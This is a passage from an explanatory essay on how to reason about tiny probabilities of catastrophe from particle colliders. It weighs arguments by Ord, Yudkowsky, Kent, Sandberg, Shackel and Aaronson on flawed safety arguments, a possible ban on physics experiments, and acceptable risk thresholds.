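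The limit of 1,000 is only an illustration, and the sum leaves out future generations. Counting them would make the bound much stricter. Ord and colleagues could find no plausible set of numbers that met the bound without substantial further argument. They concluded that the safety report should not settle the question, and asked for a group with expertise beyond physics to estimate the missing quantities. The LHC was already colliding protons when they published the paper in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010.

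### What happens if the argument is wrong

A reader called Randall raised the obvious objection in the comments on Bruce Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a blog post that reproduced the paper's abstract. Suppose he publishes a paper proving that a pink unicorn will never impale him, and one paper in 10,000 is wrong. Then 1 in 10,000 is the chance that his proof is bad, not the chance that he will be impaled.

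The formula doesn't make this mistake, because it multiplies the chance of a bad proof by P(X|¬A), which for unicorns is practically zero. But Randall's example shows how strongly the result depends on that factor. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, lowering P(X|¬A) from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the flawed-argument term from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹². Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it, yet they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants a value below 0.15 per cent. Another of Schneier's readers, corvi42, argued in support that a flaw is harmless only if the reasonable alternative theories also predict a tiny risk, which nobody can know without examining them.

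Alexander's essay explains the factor more simply. If the argument is flawed, people return to what they would have believed without it. Someone who is only 99 per cent sure of the cosmic-ray argument can use it to reduce the probability of disaster by a factor of a hundred at most. If that person started at one in a million, the result is about one in a hundred million, however small the argument's own figure is. The starting probability still has to be chosen, and one half, though fair for an election between two candidates, would be absurd for the claim that a new machine will destroy the planet.

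Experts have trusted collider safety arguments that had real flaws. The simplest version of the cosmic-ray argument overlooked the speed of the collision products, and RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the observation selection effect. The estimated risk was still very small after both flaws were corrected. This suggests that flaws in these arguments tend to be harmless, but two cases can't establish a figure of 0.15 per cent, and people might not have survived a harmful flaw to record it.

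Ord and colleagues also point out that two independent arguments are less likely to both be flawed than either one is. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. They praise Giddings and Mangano's three layers of argument for this reason. The layers share some physics, so multiplying their chances of failure would be wrong. In one place the overlap makes the case stronger, because a failure of quantum theory that made black holes stable would probably also leave them charged, and the Sun's survival is already evidence against charged black holes of that kind. With layers like these, a flaw in one need not mean much danger, which is a good reason to set P(X|¬A) low.

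### Pencils and the paper itself

According to Ord and colleagues, the argument does not forbid dropping a pencil, even if nobody can prove that any action is perfectly safe. A dropped pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and keeping hold of it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel.

Rob Adams, another commenter on Schneier's post, wrote a parody in which all matter has a hidden tendency to turn into pencil, and a pencil dropped fast enough will start the conversion. He put the chance that physicists are wrong about "pencilets" at 1 in 10,000, and the chance that pencilets are real if the physicists are wrong at 1 in 10. With six billion people at risk, he announced millions of expected deaths, but his numbers give 60,000.

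The parody shows that describing a mechanism is not enough. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related point in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), about claims that the far future could be enormously valuable. He argues that anyone can invent endless high-stakes possibilities, and that most must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. Anyone who gives one of them a substantial probability should therefore argue for that probability. Richard Yetter Chappell, whose reasoning Thorstad was criticising, replied that people reasonably disagree about what is implausible to begin with, and that neither side may treat its own starting point as the default.

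Thorstad's standard would reverse the burden of proof that Ord and colleagues set for P(X|¬A). Strangelets deserve more attention than pencilets, since Wilczek called strangelets respectable and physicists had worked out some of their properties. That justifies investigating them but not assigning any particular probability of disaster, and 0.15 per cent is high for a chain of events that requires several further things to go wrong.

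Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to their own paper, which might be flawed. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, and that if it is, readers should take safety reports at face value. In the earlier example, the risk becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. This is a tenth of their corrected figure but still a hundred times the report's. The reply works well against doubts about the method, but not against a bad value for P(X|¬A), because the 10⁻⁶ in the sum already contains one.

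### Yudkowsky's objection to the numbers

Yudkowsky published *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* on 23 July 2008, three months before Ord and colleagues submitted their paper. He accepted the worry behind the conference speaker's two figures of one in a thousand, and would not have objected to the reasoning without the figures.

Yudkowsky objected to turning a vague feeling into a number and then treating the number as though someone had measured it. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. Events that feel like one in a thousand chances don't necessarily happen one time in a thousand. He compared the problem to catching a ball. The laws of probability govern where it will land, but a fielder would do worse by calculating with them than by relying on practised instinct. In the LHC's case, he preferred to debate a general rule about experiments.

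His criticism applies more to the second figure than to the first. The October paper supports the first with rough evidence from retractions, dosing errors and failed calculations, but has nothing comparable for the second. Stating the result as a bound also meets part of his complaint, since readers don't have to adopt anyone's guess to see what they would have to believe to find the LHC acceptable.

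The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with the post in the comments. He wrote that most reasoning about social matters starts without concrete numbers, so Yudkowsky's rule would forbid numbers almost everywhere. He recommended choosing a number anyway and revising it readily if it fitted badly with the others. He thought the greater danger was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first guess. Another commenter argued that people are bad at multiplying feelings, so someone who vaguely senses that the papers may be wrong and that an error might be fatal will probably overestimate the combined chance. Writing down a guess for each and multiplying them should give a better estimate than guessing the combined chance directly.

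Rough numbers are useful when events can correct them. A reader of a later rerun of Yudkowsky's post gave the example of predicting a 70 per cent chance that Bob will be late. After such a prediction, it is hard to ignore the surprise if Bob turns up early. Nobody can learn this way from an estimate of a one in a thousand chance that a flawed safety argument will end the world. Checking numbers against one another, as Hanson advises, still helps, but it can make guesses consistent without making them accurate. As an alternative, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) promotes tools that don't require experts to guess a probability of catastrophe.

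Yudkowsky also complained that the numbers made it seem that more research could settle the matter. He argued that once people ask what happens if the analysis is wrong, "there is no possible physics paper that can ever get rid of it." He thought it 75 per cent likely that the speakers would have produced the same figures whatever physicists had published.

Ord and colleagues agree that some doubt will always remain, but think people can accept it once it is small enough for the stakes. Besides independent arguments, they recommend having other people repeat the calculations and having a "red team" look for dangers that a "blue team" has missed. They say such methods could, in many cases, make errors less likely by several orders of magnitude. Safety engineers have a similar practice. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how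 reviewers test an argument with "defeaters", challenges to particular claims or pieces of evidence.

This answers Yudkowsky's claim about what research can do, but his suspicion about the speakers is partly justified. Ord and colleagues praise the three layers of Giddings and Mangano's case but never work out how much those layers should lower the chance of a flaw. They offer one in ten thousand for that chance as a concession. Without a rule for lowering that number as the arguments improve, a physicist can't know when the work is done.

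### The doomsday lottery

Yudkowsky ended the post by admitting an inconsistency. A lottery machine with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him substantially more than the LHC did. Yet he didn't think he could make a million statements as confident as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. His fears implied a risk below one in a million, but his view of his own reliability implied a higher one. He refused to change either judgement just to make them agree, which he compared to scribbling on two maps until they matched.

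A commenter called Unknown showed that the two judgements lead to circular preferences:

1. Imagine a list of a million statements, including the one about the LHC, all of which Yudkowsky believes equally firmly. Someone will pick one at random and destroy the Earth if it is false. Yudkowsky expects more than one to be false, so he would rather face the one-in-a-million lottery.
2. Now someone picks a number from one to a million, ignores it and runs the lottery. The risk is the same as before.
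3. Change the rule for a single number. If 500,000 comes up, there is no lottery, and the Earth is destroyed only if the LHC would destroy it. Yudkowsky fears the LHC less than the lottery, so he prefers the new rule.
4. Make the same change for 499,999, using another statement from the list, and then for every other number. He is equally sure of each statement, so he should welcome every change. By the end, the lottery has gone and he faces a random pick from the list, which he rejected at the start.

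Someone with such preferences is a "money pump", because a trader could charge him a little for each change he welcomes, bring him back to where he began, and start again. A million probabilities each below one in a million add up to less than one, so he can't also expect more than one error.

Yudkowsky conceded the point in a follow-up and added a third conflicting judgement. He imagined that the LHC had a 50 per cent chance of failing each time for ordinary reasons. After 20 failures in a row, he thought, he would feel a strong urge to bet on another, because if a working LHC would destroy the world, survivors would only ever see it fail. The probability of 20 chance failures in a row is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. To become seriously suspicious at that point, he must have started with a probability of disaster near one in a million, which he had just called too high. He was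 unsure whether this kind of reasoning about survivors works, and one commenter argued that repeated breakdowns don't make a machine any more likely to be a bomb.

He did not know whether to fear the LHC more, fear the lottery less, or trust himself to make a million such statements. One commenter showed that the last is easy for some statements. Anyone can deny a million times that the next 20 random binary digits will match a particular string, and expect to be wrong about once. But those statements are reliable because they rest on a known chance process, as Alexander's lottery does, and a claim about new physics does not. Another commenter thought fearing the lottery might be sensible, because someone must have built a machine that can destroy the world, and machines sometimes go off by accident.

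## Whether a ban on new physics experiments would help a species survive

Yudkowsky wanted people to debate a general rule instead of multiplying made-up probabilities. The rule would ban physics experiments whenever people can't be absolutely certain of the arguments for their safety. *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* gives a psychological reason for this approach. Considering a rule makes people think about how often things happen, so they are likely to notice more of its consequences and remember more historical cases. If they consider only the LHC, they can easily miss that the same principle would have stopped Marie Curie.

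History is a weak test of a ban on new physics experiments because it contains only the experiments that people survived. By that record, a ban would have prevented a great deal of good and no disasters.

### Every possible species

*Should We Ban Physics?* gets around this by counting the species that did not survive. Yudkowsky borrows the physicist Max Tegmark's idea of a Level IV multiverse, in which every possible mathematical object exists, including every possible physical universe with every possible set of laws. Yudkowsky suggests weighting the universes by simplicity, so that those whose laws can be described briefly count for more in an average.

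Yudkowsky writes that intelligent beings somewhere in this multiverse have undoubtedly destroyed their world by accident. They might live on a gigantic triangular plate hanging in a void and break it, so that the pieces fall and break other plates. Or they might practise alchemy and set off a change in their atmosphere by combining certain substances for the first time.

He then asks whether a larger fraction of species, averaged over all the universes, would survive in the long term if they kept to the novelty rule until they could raise their own intelligence enough to think without error, or if they went ahead with experiments.

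Yudkowsky calls this the strongest framing for supporters of a ban but doesn't explain why. It is probably the strongest because it removes the two best arguments against a ban. A good safety record in one universe is no longer decisive, because species with equally good reasons for confidence died out in others. The comparison also counts only survival, so cures and inventions matter only if they help a species survive.

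Even on these terms, Yudkowsky thought it "at least not clear-cut" which fraction would be larger. He didn't work through the drawbacks on each side. The main drawback of a ban is delay, since a species that waits stays exposed to every other danger.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a species that experiments freely has a one in a thousand chance of destroying itself that way before it learns to think without error. This chance is an average over possible universes. Physics experiments might be harmless in 999 out of 1,000 universes and certain to destroy the species in the other one, and a species could not tell beforehand which kind it lived in. A species that bans experiments avoids this risk but takes 10,000 years longer to reach the same point.

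Let d be the yearly chance that something else wipes the species out. The extra wait of 10,000 years adds a risk of about 10,000 × d, as long as that total is small. The two policies are equally good when this added risk is one in a thousand, which means d is one in ten million.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent puts the chance that an asteroid drives humanity extinct at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. If asteroids were the only other danger, the wait would add an extinction risk of at most one in 10,000, and the ban would be the safer choice. If wars and plagues raised d to one in 100,000, the wait would add nearly 10 per cent, and the species should experiment.

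Changing other assumptions also reverses the answer. If the ban delays the species by only 100 years, it improves the species' chance of survival unless d is above one in 100,000. If the experiments have only a one in a million chance of ending the world, the risk from asteroids alone justifies running them. Experiments can also change d. Nuclear physics gave humans a new way to kill one another, and perhaps also a way to deflect an asteroid.

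The most important assumption is that the ban ends. A species that stopped new physics experiments before it had electronics might never find a way to improve its own intelligence. It would then face the risk d every year forever, and something would eventually kill it, however small d was.

### Are the imagined universes any help?

One commenter on the post objected that imagined universes are not evidence, and that however anyone weights them, people can only learn about their own world by studying its laws and contents. The commenter has a point, but the comparison doesn't need the other universes to exist. A species that knows little physics can't tell which laws it lives under, so it has to consider several possibilities. The objection gets stronger as the species learns more. Humans now understand chemistry well enough to know why mixing substances doesn't ignite the planet, so they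 no longer need to consider worlds where alchemy is fatal. For the LHC, the existence of old white dwarfs is much better evidence than an average over invented physics.

Another commenter used the simplicity weighting against the ban, drawing on *A New Kind of Science*, in which Stephen Wolfram runs many simple computer programs as though each were a small universe. The commenter sorted universes into static, repeating, random and chaotic ones, and thought that only the chaotic kind, which mix stability with change, could support life. An experiment could end such a world only if some special arrangement of matter, so rare that it never occurred naturally, set off an explosive change while similar arrangements did nothing. Laws that allowed this would have to specify the arrangement, which would make them more complicated, so they would count for little in the average.

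A reply agreed with the conclusion but pointed out that intelligent beings can easily create conditions that nature doesn't, such as by cooling a large amount of matter below 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space. Such new conditions are common, so the argument depends on their rarely causing disasters. Nuclear weapons suggest some caution about assuming this. Simple physical laws, with no special provision for uranium, allow a lump of the purified metal to explode when a slightly smaller lump does nothing. The explosion stops when the bomb blows itself apart, but it took the calculation in LA-602 to show that it would not start a self-sustaining reaction in the air.

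A third objection was that humans don't have to choose between banning physics and doing all of it now. One commenter thought most science could wait "a couple thousand years" if there were more important things to do. People already know of ways to reduce existing dangers and improve their reasoning, so they should do those before looking for benefits they can't predict. Money spent on a collider could also go to something more likely to prevent a catastrophe.

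By the illustration's arithmetic, 2,000 years is a long time to face other dangers, but the argument for a ban is much stronger if it covers only one machine. Postponing the LHC would not have delayed medicine or computing. A commenter on Sandberg's article for the Oxford Uehiro Centre proposed waiting "a decade or five" to study the problem and write a safety report that matched the stakes, and expected to lose almost none of the benefit. We would lose whatever the LHC's results would have contributed to survival in those years, which is probably little.

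### The danger of doing nothing

In *Better safe than sorry*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokingly reversed the precautionary argument. He demanded that CERN start the LHC at once and keep it running until somebody proved that it was safe to turn off. His reason was that aliens might arrive next year, find that humans had not yet produced a Higgs boson, and enslave them for being primitive.

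He made the serious version of the argument in the comments. He argued that critics assume, without any evidence, that the Earth is more likely to be destroyed if the LHC runs than if it doesn't. He thought that neither probability could be calculated and that both were too small to deserve much thought. He used the term "premature Bayesianism" for the mistake of demanding a probability for one very unlikely event while implicitly giving zero to many others that people haven't considered.

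Robin Hanson replied that Aaronson could not really believe that leaving the LHC off was more likely to cause immediate destruction. He suggested a better argument, that the LHC would help people understand things sooner and so avoid later problems. Aaronson agreed about immediate destruction but said he had no idea which choice made civilisation more likely to end by 2100. For example, he said, hiring thousands of physicists for the LHC might open jobs elsewhere for Iranians who would otherwise work on their country's nuclear programme. He didn't think this likely, and said he could invent thousands of similar stories.

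Aaronson thought that such effects, even if nobody can foresee them, would slightly favour running the machine rather than cancel out, because scientific understanding has generally done good. He believed this small benefit far outweighed the chance of a strangelet disaster. But that is a judgement about science as a whole, and another commenter asked when a discovery in high-energy physics had last had any practical significance. Aaronson's argument shows that Q is not zero, though it gives little reason to think that this particular machine lowers the overall risk.

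Experiments can also show people where the dangers are. A reader of one of Yudkowsky's later posts argued that scientists usually detect a new phenomenon through small effects before they can produce large ones. Decades of work on radioactivity taught people about radon, a naturally occurring gas that had already been poisoning them. The reader compared this to exploring the edge of a pit, but made an exception for arms races, such as the one between people and diseases. Europeans who crossed the Atlantic might have met germs that killed nine in ten of them, with no small early effects to warn them.

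Sandberg reached a similar conclusion in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons*. He imagined drawing balls from an urn after a demon had tampered with it, perhaps by adding frogs. Drawing ten ordinary balls in a row doesn't prove that there are no frogs, but it is some comfort, and he saw no way to control such risks except by experiment. Experimenting works for dangers that grow gradually. But a single strangelet or bubble of vacuum decay would give no small early warning, so the experiment that revealed the danger might also cause the disaster.

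Commenters on Aaronson's post also looked for evidence from real species. Humans have seen no sign of other civilisations, and the "Great Filter" is whatever prevents them from spreading through space. The economist James Miller quoted a suggestion that the filter might be colliders, since most civilisations could probably build one long before they could settle other planets. Dan Riley, a physicist working on the LHC, answered that this argument requires estimates of how many civilisations ought to be visible and how likely it is that colliders explain their absence. The novelist Greg Egan added that every civilisation would need to have the same blind spot about physics for colliders to be the filter. The absence of visible civilisations also doesn't favour either policy, because very cautious civilisations could be invisible too. Sandberg joked that advanced civilisations might see so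 many risks that they hide and do nothing.

### How small a risk is small enough

Miller asked Aaronson what probability of disaster would make him stop the LHC. Aaronson didn't give one, but a commenter called steven did, under *Should We Ban Physics?*. He supposed that having all future scientific knowledge before humans can enhance their intelligence is worth a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world now. If physics makes up 10 per cent of that knowledge, and the LHC will supply 1 per cent of the physics, the acceptable risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. To estimate the actual risk, he multiplied the chances that the LHC makes black holes, that they fail to decay, and that they grow fast enough to matter. He judged the result to be much smaller than this limit.

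Someone pointed out in reply that 1 per cent of the knowledge need not have 1 per cent of the value, and guessed that particle physics is worth less than average. The initial 10 per cent is a bigger problem, because it is a pure guess and the result is proportional to it. A one in ten thousand risk means 650,000 expected deaths, which is 650 times the number Ord and colleagues used for their bound.

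Kent had proposed a far stricter standard in 2002. He was reacting to the limits physicists had drawn from the Moon and supernovae, and above all to how they described those limits. The first version of the RHIC Review said a limit of 1 in 5,000, at which the expected death toll would be 1.2 million, left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the committee removed the phrase and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, though, the US government had approved RHIC based on the original version, and in October 2002 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

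Dar and colleagues used supernovae to limit the risk from RHIC to two in a hundred million over ten years, which allows up to 120 expected deaths when multiplied by the world's population. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Because people generally prefer to avoid large gambles, he reasoned, a small chance of killing everyone should be at least as unacceptable. Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

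Kent took his own standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which treat a yearly risk above one in a million as too high even when an accident would kill only about five people. The world's population is about a billion times larger, so a consistent policy would require the yearly risk of killing everyone to be far below 10⁻¹⁵. Kent then included future people, which lowered the limit to 10⁻²² a year. If ten billion people at a time live 100 years each for the billion years the Earth has left, there will be 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number alive at once.

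Kent accepted that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He also granted that an experiment's benefits might justify a looser standard, but said its supporters should then argue that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural one, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more die naturally. He also rejected the complaint that his limits would halt progress, answering that nobody had shown this and that more theory and some cautious preliminary experiments could have greatly lowered the limits for RHIC.

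That answer is too optimistic for a figure of 10⁻¹⁵. A safety argument with even a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong would meet that figure only if the yearly chance of disaster, given that the argument is wrong, were below 10⁻¹¹. People would need to be almost certain the machine was harmless before they read the report. Applying Kent's standard to every new experiment comes close to adopting the novelty rule.

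Sandberg weighed the risk against the benefits, using an argument he credits to Ord. Suppose an experiment destroys everything with probability p and otherwise makes life x times as good. The experiment is worth doing if (1 − p)x is greater than 1. For a one in a billion risk, life has to improve by only about one part in a billion. Sandberg thought particle physics had already improved life by more than that, through medical imaging, electronics and the World Wide Web, which began at CERN.

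The philosopher Nicholas Shackel's *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on* (2008) uses the same inequality to reach the opposite conclusion. Shackel finds it incredible that running the LHC for a week could add a billionth to all present and future goodness. He counts only what the machine itself adds, so the web doesn't count. Another commenter compared the benefits to ripples in a pond, which fade before they reach most of the people who will ever live. Sandberg replied that knowledge may not fade, since Pythagoras' theorem is as useful as ever. Shackel has the better case on what to count, because the web did not depend on switching on the LHC. But neither side could measure a billionth of all future goodness.

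Shackel didn't think a favourable sum would be enough. Relying on the sum would permit a 50 per cent chance of destroying all goodness in return for slightly more than doubling it, which he thought nobody should accept. He argued that people should never take an avoidable risk of destroying everything. Sandberg objected that every action carries some such risk, so the rule would forbid even writing a blog post. Shackel said he didn't want to rule out all experiments, and narrowed the rule to known hazards whose probability nobody knows. He counted a hazard as known if nobody could rule it out, and he took disagreement among physicists to show that they could not rule out an accelerator disaster. Sandberg objected that anyone could create more "known hazards" by spending an evening thinking up disasters, and he preferred to "muddle on, a bit cautiously".

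The thresholds give different verdicts on a machine with a one in a billion yearly chance of destroying the world:

| Proposed by | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| steven | At most 1 in 10,000 in total, for the LHC | Run it |
| Sandberg | The benefit must exceed about one part in a billion | Run it, if past spin-offs are a guide |
| Kent, counting people now alive | Far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year | At least a million times too risky |
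| Kent, counting future people | Far below 10⁻²² a year | At least ten trillion times too risky |
| Shackel | No avoidable known hazard of unknown probability | Stop if the one in a billion is only a guess |

In 2008, Walter Wagner, whose letter about black holes Scientific American had printed in 1999, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to halt preparations for the LHC. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reports that Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September because American courts had no jurisdiction over the machine. Wagner's appeal failed in August 2010. According to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the appeal court found that he had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and that the US government did not control the LHC. CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland and France. Johnson observed in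 *The Black Hole Case* that such obstacles had kept every lawsuit from reaching a ruling on the merits.

### Between the transistor and AI

Yudkowsky ended the post with an "even tougher question", asking whether you would advise an intelligent species to stop novel physics experiments after it works out how to build transistors and before it builds AI. He doesn't explain why he chose this interval, but it removes the worst problem with a general ban, because a species with transistors can already make computers and may not need new physics to reach AI. The ban would therefore have a plausible end and might be short.

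One commenter did not think the question was hard and would advise the species to stop. Another said the answer depended on how long the species would have to wait for AI that could prevent accidental annihilation. Waiting made sense if that AI was 5, 50 or even 500 years away, but not if it was thousands of years away and might never come.

A third argued that if Yudkowsky was right that an AI might rapidly improve itself, and that giving it safe goals is very hard, then building one is "much, much more dangerous" than creating new physical conditions. In the illustration, this danger would not change which policy is better if both kinds of species eventually build AI and face the same risk from it. But it may mean that choosing correctly about physics makes little difference to how many survive.

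Yudkowsky had the same priorities as the commenter. In September 2008, just after the LHC's first beam, he wrote that political capital, money and time would be better used on superhuman intelligence or nanotechnology than on shutting down the LHC.

Yudkowsky later called for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. His *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for TIME, responded to an open letter that had asked for a six-month pause, which he argued was far too short. More than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. He thought it could easily take at least half as long to make superhuman intelligence safe, even if "safe" meant only that it would not kill literally everyone.
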